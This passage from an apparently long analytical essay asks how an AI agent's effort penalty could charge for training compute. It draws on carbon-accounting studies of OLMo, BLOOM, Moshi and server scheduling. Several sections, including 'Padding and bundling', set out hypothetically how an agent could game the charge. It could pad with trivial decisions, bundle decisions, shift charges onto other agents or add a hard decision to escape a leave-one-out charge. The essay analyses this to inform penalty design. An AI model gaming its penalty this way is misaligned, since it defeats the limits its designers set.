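| Olmo 3 | not included | 18% of GPU-hours |

For OLMo, Morrison, Na and colleagues attribute 159 tonnes to development and 312 tonnes to the final runs. Development was therefore about half as large as the final runs, as they say in their abstract, and about a third of the total. Bashir and colleagues appear to have read it as half of the total. Morrison, Smith and Strubell make the same mistake when they restate the earlier result, although Morrison and Strubell worked on both papers. López-Rauhut and colleagues correctly attribute two thirds of the total to the final runs. The 312 tonnes also depend on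 which runs count as final, since about 29 of them come from six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released.

Estimates of BLOOM's carbon emissions increase fivefold as more of the project is counted. Luccioni and colleagues estimate 24.7 tonnes for the electricity used to run the training code. Keeping the servers switched on, together with the network, storage and cooling, adds 14.6 tonnes, and manufacturing the equipment adds 11.2, for a total of 50.5. Bashir and colleagues put the whole project at 123.8 tonnes by including experiments, failed runs and evaluation.

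The 37% also appears in *BLOOM* (2022), the report on the model itself, but it does not match these tonnages. The final run is 20% of the 123.8-tonne total if counted as 24.7 tonnes, 32% if counted as 39.3, and 41% if counted as 50.5. Most likely, the 37% was calculated using only the electricity for running code, for both the final run and the whole project, which would put the project total at about 67 tonnes on that basis. López-Rauhut and colleagues, who count by compute, give 31%.

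The Moshi figures are the most detailed, because Kyutai shared its logs of 3,534 training runs and the overall totals for the underlying language model. Creating Moshi took about 3 million GPU-hours. Designing the system and tuning its settings took 71% of them. Ablation studies, in which researchers retrain a system with one part removed or changed to see what that part contributes, took 11% together with safety analyses. Failed runs took 10%, and debugging took about as much as the final training. Final training made up a larger share for familiar components, at 15.5% for the language model, a well-understood type, compared with 0.9% for the component that turns sound into units the model can process. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the low overall share of final training partly to Moshi's novelty and partly to Kyutai being a new laboratory, with no earlier projects whose work could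 be left out of the count.

Experimentation seems to be taking a growing share of compute, even for language models. Development used 82.2% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours that went into Olmo 3. Morrison, Smith and Strubell attribute the rise to the number of training stages, each with its own round of experiments. They also cite an estimate from financial disclosures that final runs account for only 10% to 23% of research computing budgets at three major AI companies.

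An environmental accountant has good reason to include all of this, because a failed run emits as much carbon per hour as a successful one. In an effort penalty, T instead stands for the optimization that went into the policy, and some GPU-hours contributed more to that than others.

Experiments that compare designs clearly belong in T, because a developer who trains fifty versions and keeps the best has searched over policies, much as a player who buys fifty tickets has searched over tickets. Moshi's failed runs are a weaker case, since runs are marked as failed in the logs when they performed too badly to help in choosing settings. Most of the ablations and safety analyses came after the final training and could not have shaped the released model. Including them would also increase the charge on a system because it had been checked for safety. On this reasoning, about three quarters of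 Moshi's compute would count toward T, which is far more than the final run alone but less than the life-cycle total.

Data that other programs generate is harder to leave out. Producing synthetic training data and filtering prompts for Olmo 3 took 4.9 million GPU-hours on a different supercomputer, which are not included in the 8.34 million. For the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues, the engine did nearly all of the search when it estimated the positions, so counting only the network's own training would exclude the work that the network learned to imitate. The engine's development is one step further back, and the balance of Bullard and Herendeen suggests including a share of it in proportion to how much of the engine's total output went into the network.

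Reinforcement learning makes T and r harder to separate. During reasoning training, Olmo 3's larger Think model wrote answers averaging over 10,000 tokens, whose scores the developers used to adjust it. Generating these answers consumed 87% of the energy of Think's own training stages. Morrison, Smith and Strubell describe this as functionally identical to running a deployed model at scale. Whether generating an answer counts toward T or r therefore depends on whether the answer is used to change the parameters or is read by a user.

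Developers may also keep training a model after release, and Bashir and colleagues see two ways to account for this. One is to add each update to the original total and recalculate the charges. The other is to treat each update as a new model with its own account, which is tidier but makes the charge change abruptly on the day of the update. Suppose the policy in the running example gets an update of 50,000 units after 600 decisions. If the update is added to the original training, the charge for each of the remaining 400 decisions rises by 125 units. If the update starts a new account that excludes the original training, the charge for each is only 125 units, although the policy has had at least as much training as it had the day before.

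### What concerns compute and what concerns only carbon

Published emissions figures vary partly because models train on different sources of electricity. BLOOM trained on French electricity, at 57 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, while the earlier language model GPT-3 used electricity at 429 grams. Bashir and colleagues give 25 tonnes for BLOOM and 502 for GPT-3. The grids explain a factor of 7.5 in that twentyfold gap, which leaves a factor of about 2.7 for everything else. One of the original OLMo models used 149 megawatt-hours but is listed at zero tonnes because it trained in a facility that runs entirely on hydroelectric power. A penalty on emissions would be zero for that training, although the network learned just as much as it would have with electricity from any other source.

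The account therefore leaves out the power grid, water use and manufacturing, which reduces the uncertainty considerably. The first doubling in BLOOM's fivefold increase, from 24.7 to 50.5 tonnes, comes from idle electricity and hardware, not from additional computing for the model. Only the step to the whole project adds computation, by a factor of about 2.5.

GPU-hours are a better measure than tonnes for this purpose, but still a rough one. In the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, the processors that updated the model were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for the model to finish generating text. An hour on the chips that generated the synthetic data also isn't equivalent to an hour on the chips that trained the model, which is why Morrison, Smith and Strubell report the two separately. Counting arithmetic operations would avoid both problems, but few projects publish such counts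 for their experiments. The harder questions of which activities to include and how to divide a training run that serves many purposes apply equally to compute and carbon.

### One base model, many deployers

If the developers of Think and Instruct each reported all the compute used to build their model, the two reports would add up to 2,345,513 GPU-hours. The actual total was 1,224,601. The difference is the compute used for the shared base, which both reports would include. This overcount grows as more organizations use the same model. Bashir and colleagues point out that if every organization that deploys Meta's openly released Llama 3 reported all of its training emissions, the same emissions would be counted thousands of times, and that if none did, the emissions would not be counted at all.

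In their view, none of ISO 14044's allocation procedures fits this case well. Physical division would require knowing each deployer's share of total use, which nobody can observe for an open model. Economic division would require revenue figures that companies will not disclose. System expansion fails because the products built on the base model do not substitute for one another.

Fernandez, Na and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Language Models with Life Cycle Assessment*, propose to study when a shared base pays for itself. It does so once

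cost of the base = the sum, over all models built on it, of (cost from scratch − cost from the base).

Each term on the right is what one deployer saves, which is also the most it could fairly pay under the principle that nobody should pay more than the cost of going alone. These savings are hard to measure because hardly anyone trains such a model from scratch. Fernandez and colleagues also consider a point that is easier to measure, where the combined cost of adapting the base equals the cost of the base itself. At Olmo 3's figures, reaching that point would take about 12 variants like Think or 157 like Instruct.

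Double counting does less harm in a penalty than in a carbon report, because nobody adds up the penalties of separate agents. Charging one agent for all the compute used to train its base model does not raise the penalty of another agent charged for the same compute. Leaving compute out is more serious. Bashir and colleagues consider a convention in which only the original trainer reports the base model's training, while deployers report their own adaptation and use. An agent built on Instruct would then be charged for at most 7,128 GPU-hours and none of the 1.1 million that preceded them, so its penalty would omit nearly as much training compute as a run-time meter does. Under another convention, each deployer would declare a fraction and explain its method, which would let deployers choose their own agents' penalties. Bashir and colleagues also suggest that the trainer could publish a fixed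 amount to add for every call to the model. This would cover every deployer, but the trainer would have to estimate the number of future calls to set the amount.

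## What happens when training is averaged over expected uses?

The simplest way to set a fixed amount per call is to average. The developer estimates N, the number of decisions the policy will make in its lifetime, and gives each of them the same charge,

c = T / N.

In the running example, this makes each decision's share 1,000, whether the decision is easy or hard, and the penalty on each becomes λ(r + 1,000).

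Carbon accountants already divide training emissions this way. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* treats a trained model as a capital good, like a factory machine whose cost a firm spreads over everything the machine makes. Its central case assumes that training emits 10,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and that the model processes 100 trillion tokens, which comes to 0.1 kg per million tokens. A hypothetical finance company that uses 17.6 billion tokens a year therefore adds 1.8 tonnes to its accounts for training. In *Position*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) include a similar term in their formula for the full cost of using a model once, dividing the cost of experiments and training by the number of inferences, or runs of the trained model, over its lifetime.

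To apply the formula, a developer has to decide what counts as one use and then guess how many uses there will be.

### What counts as one use?

Requests are the easiest unit to count, because most serving systems already log them for billing. But a classification that takes one token and a conversation of 4,000 tokens both count as one request. Bashir and colleagues cite measurements in which the compute used per request varied sixfold within one model and more than 25-fold across types of task. Charging by the request therefore overcharges simple requests and undercharges complex ones. An effort penalty based on requests also adds the same amount to any two actions that take one request each, so it cannot change which of them the agent prefers.

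Tokens give a finer measure for language models, and developers already bill by them. But they have no meaning for images or sound, and they can mislead even for text. Bashir and colleagues note that a reasoning step of 50 tokens can consume more resources than a simple answer of 500. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* adds that the number of tokens is a poor guide to the quality of the work, so a measure of volume can be too lenient on long, low-value text. A penalty per token can also be too lenient on short, harmful outputs. An agent can lower the charge by writing less, and a command to delete a database would incur a smaller charge than a longer explanation of why not to delete it.

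Processor-seconds follow resource use most closely and work for text, images and sound alike, but they are harder to forecast. Bashir and colleagues compare this to transport, where emissions per passenger-kilometer are fairer than emissions per vehicle-kilometer but harder to predict, because an analyst has to know how full the buses will be. Likewise, a developer who charges by processor time has to forecast both how many requests will arrive and how difficult they will be.

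The last candidate is value, such as revenue or completed tasks. Bashir and colleagues object that the same model would look more efficient the more profitably someone deployed it. In a penalty, dividing by value also only raises the coefficient on run-time compute, as shown in the previous section. Bashir and colleagues recommend tokens for services that handle only text and processor-seconds for comparisons across different kinds of model.

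### When the charge follows run-time compute

Processor time might seem the best unit for a penalty too, since a decision that uses more computation would carry more of the training. Let R be the total run-time compute of all the policy's decisions. A decision that uses r_i then carries the fraction r_i/R of T, and its penalty is

λ(r_i + T × r_i/R) = λ(1 + T/R) × r_i.

The charges account for all of the training compute, because the fractions add up to 1. But the right-hand side is a penalty on run-time compute, with λ multiplied by (1 + T/R). The designers could have gotten the same penalty by ignoring training and choosing a larger λ.

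The charge also falls on the wrong decisions. Suppose that run-time compute in the running example still totals 250,000 units but varies between decisions. For 500 decisions, the answer is already in the network's weights, and the policy uses only 50 units each. For the other 500, it reasons at length and uses 450 units each. T/R is 4, so each decision's training charge is four times its run-time compute, or 200 units for the first group and 1,800 for the second. The decisions whose answers training put into the weights therefore carry the smallest share of the training compute. If the developer trains for longer and the policy learns to answer more questions from memory, those decisions will carry a smaller share too.

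The ticket machine shows what this does to behavior. The trained player practiced on 100,000 tickets and now buys one ticket per game, so after G games her total run-time purchases are G tickets. At 0.02 a ticket, each game costs her

0.02 × (1 + 100,000/G).

The untrained player has no training cost, and her average cost is 0.10 per game. The trained player's cost per game is the same if she plays 25,000 games. If she plays more than that, she again counts as the more restrained player under the penalty. If she plays fewer than about 2,060 games, a ticket costs her more than 0.99, so she does better not to play. She never picks a milder ticket, however many games she plays.

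### Forecasting lifetime use

Bashir and colleagues suggest starting from how long earlier models lasted. They list about 13 months for Claude 2, 14 for Llama 2, 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 25 for GPT-4, which gives their range of 13 to 25 months. This evidence is thin because all four models came out in 2023, and because they count a model's life as over when its developer withdraws it or a successor appears, although people may keep using the older model for some time. They also list Llama 3 as "13+ months (ongoing)", but the paper was published in July 2026, more than two years after that model's release in April 2024.

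The number of uses is harder to predict than the number of months. A model becomes obsolete when someone releases a better one, not by wearing out, and its developer cannot know at training time when that will be. Use can also rise suddenly. Bashir and colleagues report that ChatGPT traffic rose 55% after the release of GPT-4o. If a model's total lifetime use were 55% higher, its charge per request would be 35% lower (they give 40%).

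They then calculate how much of a request's emissions come from training for different numbers of requests. In the table below, the narrow boundary counts the final training run, and the wide one counts the whole development project.

| Requests per day | Training's share, narrow boundary | Training's share, wide boundary | Training energy per request, narrow boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 94% | 99% | 8.2 Wh |
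| 100 million | 63% | 89% | 0.82 Wh |
| 2.5 billion | 6% | 25% | 0.033 Wh |
| 10 billion | 2% | 8% | 0.008 Wh |

The shares come from Bashir and colleagues, who assume that training took about 45,000 megawatt-hours. They do not state how long the model stays in service or how much energy each request uses. A lifetime of 18 months and 0.5 watt-hours per request reproduce every share in the narrow column to within one percentage point, provided that training and use draw on equally clean electricity. The last column is calculated from the same lifetime. These assumptions look reasonable, but the results are sensitive to them. Google reports a median of 0.24 watt-hours for a text prompt in its Gemini apps, which would raise training's share at 100 million requests a day from 63% to 77%. All eight authors work at Amazon, which sells the computing that both training and serving require.

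The thousandfold fall in the last column is a serious problem if the charge is used as a penalty, because the network, the request and the answer are all unchanged. The most widely used policy gets the smallest charge per decision, although a flaw in it would affect the most people.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* finds a similar spread. Training makes up 83% of the finance company's AI emissions if the model processes 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime, and 5% if it processes a quadrillion. The central estimate is 100 trillion, based on about 100 million daily users, 500 tokens per query and two years of service. Those figures imply nearly three queries per user per day, since one would give only 36.5 trillion tokens. The estimate could easily be too low. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that an internal dashboard at Meta showed its roughly 85,000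 employees using more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is three fifths of the lifetime estimate, though the dashboard may have covered several models.

Small models are hard to forecast for a different reason. In a worked example with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Fernandez and colleagues find that the charge per inference remains extremely sensitive to lifetime use until the model has run at least tens of billions of times. Many models never run that often, so their average charge depends mostly on the forecast.

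Published totals seldom include enough detail to calculate T/N. Willison (2025), in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, relays figures from the French developer Mistral for its model Mistral Large 2. After 18 months of use, the model had caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions, and a 400-token response added 1.14 grams. But Mistral combined training and inference in one figure, as Willison complains, and the numbers he relays do not include a count of responses, so a reader cannot work out T/N from them. Dividing the total by 1.14 grams gives only an upper limit of about 18 billion such responses, which assumes that training emitted nothing.

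Some carbon accountants avoid forecasting uses by accounting for training separately. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends this as an interim measure, though it also proposes a default rate per token. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes a standard with a provider score that covers training and a consumer score that covers use. Each party's score covers the emissions that party can reduce. If designers of an effort penalty divided charges the same way, the agent would bear only the run-time penalty, and any charge for training would fall on the developer.

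### Correcting the rate afterward

A developer's forecast of how many requests a model will serve is usually wrong. Bashir and colleagues propose revising it every quarter or every year and applying the new rate to later requests. After retiring the model, the developer divides T by the number of requests the model actually served and updates its previously published figures.

Suppose the policy in the running example makes only 500 decisions before it is retired. At the fixed rate of 1,000 units per decision, the charges recover 500,000 units, half of T. The final reconciliation raises the charge to 2,000 units per decision, which recovers all of T. But this rate is known only after the last decision, so it could not have influenced any of the policy's decisions.

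Revising the rate along the way helps with this, but it means that identical decisions can receive different charges. Suppose the developer learns after 400 decisions that only 100 more will follow. The charges so far have covered 400,000 units, so each remaining decision must carry 6,000 to cover the other 600,000, up from 1,000 the day before. The jump matters little in a carbon report, because the final reconciliation smooths it out, but an agent penalized at the new rate would have to act on it.

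Corrections can also reduce use, which then requires further corrections. Suppose there are 1,000 possible decisions, with values spaced evenly between 0 and 4,000, and the agent weighs each one separately. (This example again omits run-time compute and sets λ to 1.) At a charge of 1,000, the agent declines the 250 decisions worth less than that. The developer now has to divide T among 750 decisions, so the charge rises to 1,333. The agent declines another 83, the charge rises to 1,500, and so on. The charge approaches 2,000 as the number of remaining decisions approaches 500.

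If the values run only up to 3,600, the process does not settle. No charge can recover more than 900,000 units, so the charge keeps rising until the agent stops using the policy, even though the 1,000 decisions are worth about 1.8 million in total, well above the compute used in training. An agent that counted its lifetime total would avoid this problem, but only because the charge would not influence its choices among decisions.

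In both versions, the agent gives up its least valuable decisions first. An action that exploits a flaw in the objective scores very well, so it is among the last the agent gives up.

### Padding and bundling

The agent may also be able to change the number of uses on purpose. Diluting the running example with 9,000 trivial decisions, as before, cuts the charge per decision to 100, so the 100 hard decisions together carry 10,000 units instead of 100,000. Bundling ten of the original 1,000 decisions into one lowers the count to 991 and raises the charge to about 1,009, but the ten then share a single charge instead of carrying 10,000 units between them.

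How much the agent gains depends on whether the developer corrects the rate.

| What the agent does | Charge on each, fixed rate | Total, fixed rate | Charge on each, corrected rate | Total, corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 1,000 decisions | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Adds 9,000 trivial ones | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Presents ten of the 1,000 as one | 1,000 | 991,000 | 1,009 | 1,000,000 |
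| Presents all 1,000 as 100 plans of ten | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

A fixed rate deters padding, since every trivial decision adds another 1,000 to the charge, but it lets the agent avoid nine tenths of the charge by bundling. Correcting the rate keeps the total at T, so bundling everything gains nothing, but padding then adds only the run-time compute that the trivial decisions use. If several agents share a policy, bundling can still lower one agent's charge under a corrected rate. The ten bundled decisions in the third row are charged 8,991 units less, which the correction spreads over the other 990 decisions at about 9 units each. If those belong to other deployers' agents, those agents bear the charge that the bundler avoids.

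Both tactics have real counterparts. Copilot, an AI coding assistant, used to bill by the request. Under a rule that GitHub (2025) announced for its coding agent, a whole session counted as one request, regardless of how complex the task was or how many files the agent modified. *Tips for Batching Requests in GitHub Copilot's Agent Mode*, a post on a user's blog, points out that asking a model to analyze 30 documents at once uses only one request, and advises readers on how to combine tasks. GitHub (2026) announced that it would bill by tokens from June 1, explaining that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same amount. The company had been absorbing much of the difference.

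Roytburg relays a *Financial Times* report that Amazon employees padded their token use by running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard. According to Fortune (2026), companies that had tracked use this way soon stopped. The employees had no average charge to lower, but their tokens would have lowered one, because useless tokens count the same as useful ones in a usage log. The episode also shows that people other than the agent can distort N, even when it counts tokens instead of requests.

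Both tactics are less effective when use is measured in processor time. If each trivial decision uses a hundredth of the compute of an ordinary one, adding 9,000 of them lowers the charge on an ordinary decision only from 1,000 to 917. Bundling achieves nothing, because a plan of ten moves is charged for all the compute used to produce it. But measuring use this way turns the training charge into a larger run-time penalty, which adds no information about training. Counting requests keeps the charge separate from r but leaves it open to manipulation.

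### The case for averaging

Averaging requires only two numbers, T and a count of uses. Auditors can check both against the developer's logs, and any two auditors with the same logs will calculate the same charge. They don't need to know which decisions were hard or how well a policy with less training would have done. A provisional rate gives the agent a figure before it acts, and the final correction makes the charges add up to T. Bashir and colleagues argue that consistent measurement with stated limitations is better than waiting for a consensus that may never come. Their argument is a good one for a carbon report, where a rough figure still informs the reader. It is weaker for a penalty, because a flat charge, however accurate, doesn't change which of two actions the agent chooses.

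Averaging is more useful for choosing between systems. Suppose a developer can either use the trained policy, at 250 units of run-time compute per decision, or run a search program that needs no training, at 800 units. A run-time meter always favors the policy. With training averaged over 1,000 decisions, the policy costs 1,250 units per decision and the search program is cheaper. Over 10,000 decisions the policy costs 350 and wins. The two are equal where

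250 + 1,000,000/N = 800,

which is at about 1,818 decisions. Here a flat charge is enough, because only one of the two options carries it. The developer can no longer make a system look frugal just by moving its computation from run time into training, unless the system will see enough use to justify the move. The comparison does depend on an honest count, as an agent could tip it back toward the policy by adding 819 decisions that serve no purpose.

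## Should a decision pay for training that is already spent?

The search program can use less total compute than the trained policy only while the developer can still choose not to train. Suppose the developer has already used the million units on training, and 1,000 decisions lie ahead. Making them with the policy takes another 250,000 units of run-time compute, while making them with the search program takes 800,000. If each decision is charged an equal share of the training, the agent compares 1,250 units per decision for the policy with 800 for the search program, and picks the search program. This uses 550,000 more units than running the policy would, and recovers none of the million used on training.

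The usual argument against charging a decision for past training is that the training compute is a sunk cost, which no present choice can change. The marginal charge for a decision is the training compute used if the policy makes the decision, minus the training compute used if it doesn't. After training, both amounts equal the total training compute, T, so the charge is zero.

If the aim is to save computation, the argument is correct. But accepting it means going back to a penalty on run-time compute alone, under which the trained player at the ticket machine counts as the more restrained one.

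### What each decision would have saved

One way to keep training in the account is to judge each decision from a point before training. The leave-one-out charge is the training compute that the developer would have saved had this one decision not been needed. If V(S) is the least training that a set S of decisions needs, the charge for decision i is

V(all decisions) − V(all decisions except i).

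In the running example, removing one of the 100 hard decisions would have saved no training compute, because the other 99 still need the full million units. The charge for that decision is therefore zero, as it is for every other decision, hard or easy. Together the charges cover none of T, although removing all 100 hard decisions would have saved 900,000 units.

If the policy faced only one hard decision, removing that decision would cut the necessary training from 1,000,000 units to 100,000, so the decision would be charged 900,000. Adding a second hard decision reduces the charge on both to zero, because removing either one leaves the other, which still needs the full training. An agent could escape the whole charge by attempting one more hard decision than it had planned. If each decision were instead charged an average share of the training, the agent would need an enormous number of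 extra decisions to bring the charge close to zero.

### Servers that are already built

Carbon accounting offers an example of how decisions go wrong when they count emissions that have already occurred. *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy* (Bashir, Gohil and colleagues, 2024) compares three metrics for assigning jobs to servers a data center already owns. The first counts only the emissions from the electricity a job uses. The second, Software Carbon Intensity (SCI), adds a share of the emissions from manufacturing the server that runs the job. The third also adds a share of the manufacturing emissions from idle servers.

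Their smallest example has two servers, one with a 2019 processor and one with a processor from late 2023. The newer processor does the same work with about a third less electricity, but making it caused about four times the emissions per unit of performance. The figures below are grams of CO2 per year for each point of a benchmark score.

| What the metric counts | Older server | Newer server | Choice |
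|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.83 | 0.56 | Newer |
| Electricity and the chosen server's manufacture (SCI) | 0.94 | 1.01 | Older |
| Electricity and both servers' manufacture | 1.39 | 1.12 | Newer |

Both servers exist whichever one runs the job, so the last row gives the data center's actual total. Following SCI raises that total by 24%, from 1.12 to 1.39. The third metric leads to the right choice because it adds the same manufacturing emissions to both options, so they cancel, as a flat charge would. Bashir, Gohil and colleagues don't expect anyone to use this metric, since it requires data on every server and job in the data center, and counting electricity alone leads to the same choice.

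The reasoning extends to any number of servers. Let M be a server's manufacturing emissions and O its emissions from electricity. If the data center runs k of its servers, its total is

the sum of M over all servers, plus the sum of O over the k servers it runs.

The first sum is the same however jobs are assigned, so the best choice is the k servers with the lowest O. Ranking by SCI instead selects the k servers with the lowest M + O, which can include inefficient servers whose manufacture emitted little carbon.

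Bashir, Gohil and colleagues also tested this on the inventory of an academic data center at MIT, with 740 servers and 15 types of processor, the oldest in use for 17 years. Filling the servers in the order SCI recommends added nearly 30% to total emissions in the worst case. It added nothing when the data center was empty or full, because the order then makes no difference. When they spread the manufacturing emissions over each server's whole time in service, SCI added more than 5% at utilizations between 27% and 78%. When they spread them over only the first five years, it typically added more than 10% across a slightly wider range, because servers older than that are assigned no manufacturing emissions, however much electricity they use.

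The size of these effects is uncertain. The team placed each job once and did not replay the arrivals and departures of real jobs. The results also assume very clean electricity. In the two-server example, at 14 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the older server scores 0.34 lower on manufacture and 0.27 higher on electricity. If the electricity were about 26% dirtier, SCI would favor the newer server too. The paper elsewhere puts Swedish electricity at 20 grams, which is enough to change the result. The MIT calculation uses 10 grams. At 57 grams, the figure for the French grid that powered BLOOM's training, SCI would rank the 15 processor types in the same order as electricity alone, except for one neighboring pair.

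The estimates include only the processors, whose manufacture emitted between 9 and 101 kg of CO2 each. Luccioni and colleagues estimate about 2,500 kg for a whole server without graphics processors. Counting whole servers could make the distortion much larger or remove it, depending on how the other parts differ between old and new machines. The argument from the two sums holds either way, but the 30% figure should not be applied to other data centers.

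Bashir, Gohil and colleagues conclude that buying servers and assigning jobs are separate decisions that need separate metrics. A purchasing team choosing a replacement should count manufacture, which it can still avoid, while a scheduler that assigns jobs from second to second should count only electricity. Under this split, an effort penalty would again charge the agent only for run-time compute.

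However, a server's manufacturing emissions end when it leaves the factory, whereas the optimization that went into a policy affects every action the policy takes. The sunk-cost argument shows that a charge on decisions cannot reduce the compute already used for training, but the charge could still be a useful measure of how much optimization is behind an action, which was the reason for wanting one.

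### The case for counting hardware anyway

The opposing view has the backing of an international standard. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* defines the metric as

SCI = (E × I + M) / R.

E is the energy a program uses, in kilowatt-hours, and I is the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour. M is the program's share of the emissions from making and disposing of its hardware, and R is the number of units of service, such as requests. ISO/IEC's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification* (2024) is the version that the two international standards bodies published.

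The share M depends on how much of the hardware the program reserves and for how long. If manufacturing a server emitted 1,000 kg and the server will last four years, an hour of the whole machine accounts for about 28 grams. A program that reserves a quarter of the processors for that hour is assigned about 7 grams. For a trained policy, the same method would average T over the policy's lifetime. The specification lists the training of machine-learning models among the supporting systems that a score may include.

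Under the standard, a program's score has to fall when the program needs less hardware. Suppose an engineer rewrites a program so that it reserves half as many processors but uses the same electricity. A metric based on electricity alone would show no improvement. The processors have already been made, but the rewrite frees some of them for other programs, so the operator may be able to buy fewer servers next year.

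Bashir, Irwin and Shenoy (2023) give further reasons for counting manufacturing emissions in *On the Promise and Pitfalls of Optimizing Embodied Carbon*. Counting them encourages companies to keep equipment longer and choose cleaner suppliers, and stops companies from hiding emissions by outsourcing the polluting work. But they oppose adding manufacturing emissions to those from electricity. Every company along a supply chain counts the emissions of the companies before it, so the manufacturing figure grows with the length of the chain and comes to dominate the sum.

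The argument from future purchases is weaker for training than for hardware. A processor that one program reserves isn't available to another, so more use eventually requires more processors. But once trained, a policy can make ten times as many decisions without a second training run, although the extra use can make more training worthwhile, as the calculation below shows.

### Reconciling the two

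In *Measuring for Reporting vs. Measuring for Action*, Hussain, who directs the Green Software Foundation, treats reporting emissions and deciding how to reduce them as purposes that need different metrics. Wiesner and colleagues accept that the purposes differ but want the numbers to agree. They argue that an engineering team has little reason to trust a metric if improvements on it never appear in the official report.

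Their reconciled SCI starts from the emissions of the electricity each workload uses. It then calculates a residual,

residual = the provider's reported total − the sum of E × I over all workloads,

and divides that among the workloads too. An even split would ignore what caused the emissions, so Wiesner and colleagues separate the part that grows with energy use from the part that grows with the amount of hardware the provider has to keep ready.

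In their language-model example, electricity above idle accounts for 58 kg of the reported 100 kg of emissions, leaving a residual of 42 kg. They attribute about 12 kg of the residual to energy use and 30 kg to capacity, using proportions they chose for illustration. They divide the 12 kg in proportion to the emissions from electricity, and the 30 kg so that work done while the shared pool of machines is busy is assigned more. Each token is weighted by the square of how full the pool is, so a token processed at 90% full is assigned nine times the capacity charge of one processed at 30%. The charge ranges from 16 to 139 grams per million tokens, compared with 72 under an even split.

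The weights favor quiet hours because providers may have to buy enough hardware for the busiest ones. Moving flexible work out of the busy hours doesn't change how many machines the provider has already bought, but it can reduce how many it needs later. The metric therefore divides past emissions according to what drives future ones, which gives a complete set of charges some useful influence on behavior.

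It only partly solves the sunk-carbon problem. Within one service, region and month, using older machines does not reduce the carbon assigned to a customer, so the mistake in the two-server example does not arise. But the age of a provider's machines still affects its reported total, so a region full of old servers could appear to have lower emissions. Wiesner and colleagues also leave choosing and testing the capacity weights to future work.

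The residual can be negative. For Amazon's EC2 service, their own estimates were about twice the provider's reported electricity emissions for idle machines and five times for moderately busy ones. If the capacity part is negative, a workload that adds more to the peaks receives a larger credit, although the weights are meant to charge it more.

For training compute, the method would give the right total but little guidance on how to divide it among decisions. No measurement can trace any of T to a particular decision, so all of T would be residual, and each decision's charge would depend entirely on the weights used to divide it.

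### When training is still to be chosen

Before training, T isn't sunk, and the developer can adjust it to the expected number of decisions. A policy with more training can often reach an equally good decision with less run-time compute. How strong this trade-off is has to be measured, but a simple assumption makes it possible to work out the charges. Suppose that

T × r = K, with K = 1,000,000,000,

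so that doubling the training halves the run-time compute per decision. With n decisions, the total compute is

T + n × r = T + nK/T.

Raising T by one unit adds 1 to the first term and saves nK/T² in the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

T = √(nK).

For n = 1,000, the best T is 1,000,000 units, and r is 1,000 rather than the 250 in the earlier comparison. Together, the decisions use another 1,000,000 units at run time, so training accounts for half of the 2,000,000-unit total.

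If the developer expects 1,001 decisions instead of 1,000, the best T rises to about 1,000,500 and r falls by about half a unit. That saves about 500 units of run-time compute across the original 1,000 decisions. The training charge for a decision therefore depends on how and when someone calculates it.

| Method | Training charge for one decision |
|---|---|
| Averaging T over all decisions | 1,000 |
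| Counting the extra training that one more expected decision causes | 500 |
| Counting the extra training after T is spent | 0 |

Each additional expected decision now raises the best T a little, so its counterfactual charge is 500 units. When training came in only two useful sizes, the charge was either zero or 900,000. The charges still don't add up to T, since 1,000 of them total only half of it. That fraction depends on the assumed trade-off between training and run-time compute. If doubling the training cut run-time compute to a quarter, the counterfactual charge would be a third of the average, and if it cut run-time compute by only about 30%, the charge would be two thirds.

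Adding the 1,001st decision increases training compute by 500 units, but the extra training reduces compute for the other decisions by 500. The new decision also uses about 1,000 units of its own at run time, so total compute rises by about 1,000, which is r. This is an instance of the envelope theorem. When the developer has already chosen the best T, a small change in T makes almost no difference to the total.

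So even before training, an agent that wanted to reduce total compute would have no reason to count more than r for one additional decision. If the goal is to save compute, this supports the run-time meter, as long as the developer chooses the T that minimizes the total. But the 500 extra units still go into training the policy, so every action it takes has slightly more optimization behind it. If the penalty is meant to limit optimization, the savings at run time do not cancel that added optimization.

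### Use that causes later training

Developers replace policies, and they may decide how much to train the next one based on how much people used the last. The compute for those later training runs has not yet been spent. The calculations that follow extend the model above and do not come from a published source.

If the developer expects the next policy to make as many decisions as the present one, each extra decision today adds about 500 units to the next training run. If the developer raises the forecast by only half a decision for each extra one, the increase is about 250. Wiesner and colleagues use similar reasoning to charge more for busy hours, when present demand may lead to future purchases.

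Using a policy can also lead to more training of it. Suppose that after 1,000 decisions, the developer concludes from the usage logs that another 4,000 will follow. With the existing policy, those decisions would take 4,000,000 units of run-time compute. Another 1,000,000 units of training would reduce r from 1,000 to 500, so the same decisions would take 2,000,000. Total further compute would fall from 4,000,000 to 3,000,000, which gives the developer good reason to train again. The earlier decisions helped cause that training because they produced the usage logs.

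A charge for future training has one practical advantage over a corrected average. If an agent pads its usage with trivial decisions, the developer's forecast rises, so each trivial decision carries its own charge. Under a corrected average, the same padding lowers the charge on every other decision.

But a charge for future training runs depends on how the developer makes forecasts, which the agent may not know. It also concerns the wrong policy, because the charge is zero if the developer plans no successor and no further training, even though the present policy has had the same amount of training either way. Charging for future runs discourages use that leads to more training, but it doesn't measure how much training went into the action the agent is about to take.

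### Judging before and after training

An agent that counts only the training it can still affect may prefer different decisions before and after training. In the running example, suppose each of the 100 hard decisions is worth 5,000, λ is 1, and run-time compute is ignored. Together the decisions are worth 500,000, but making them requires 900,000 more units of training, so before training the agent judges them not worth making. Once the developer has fully trained the policy, the agent no longer subtracts that training from the value of the hard decisions, so it makes all of them.

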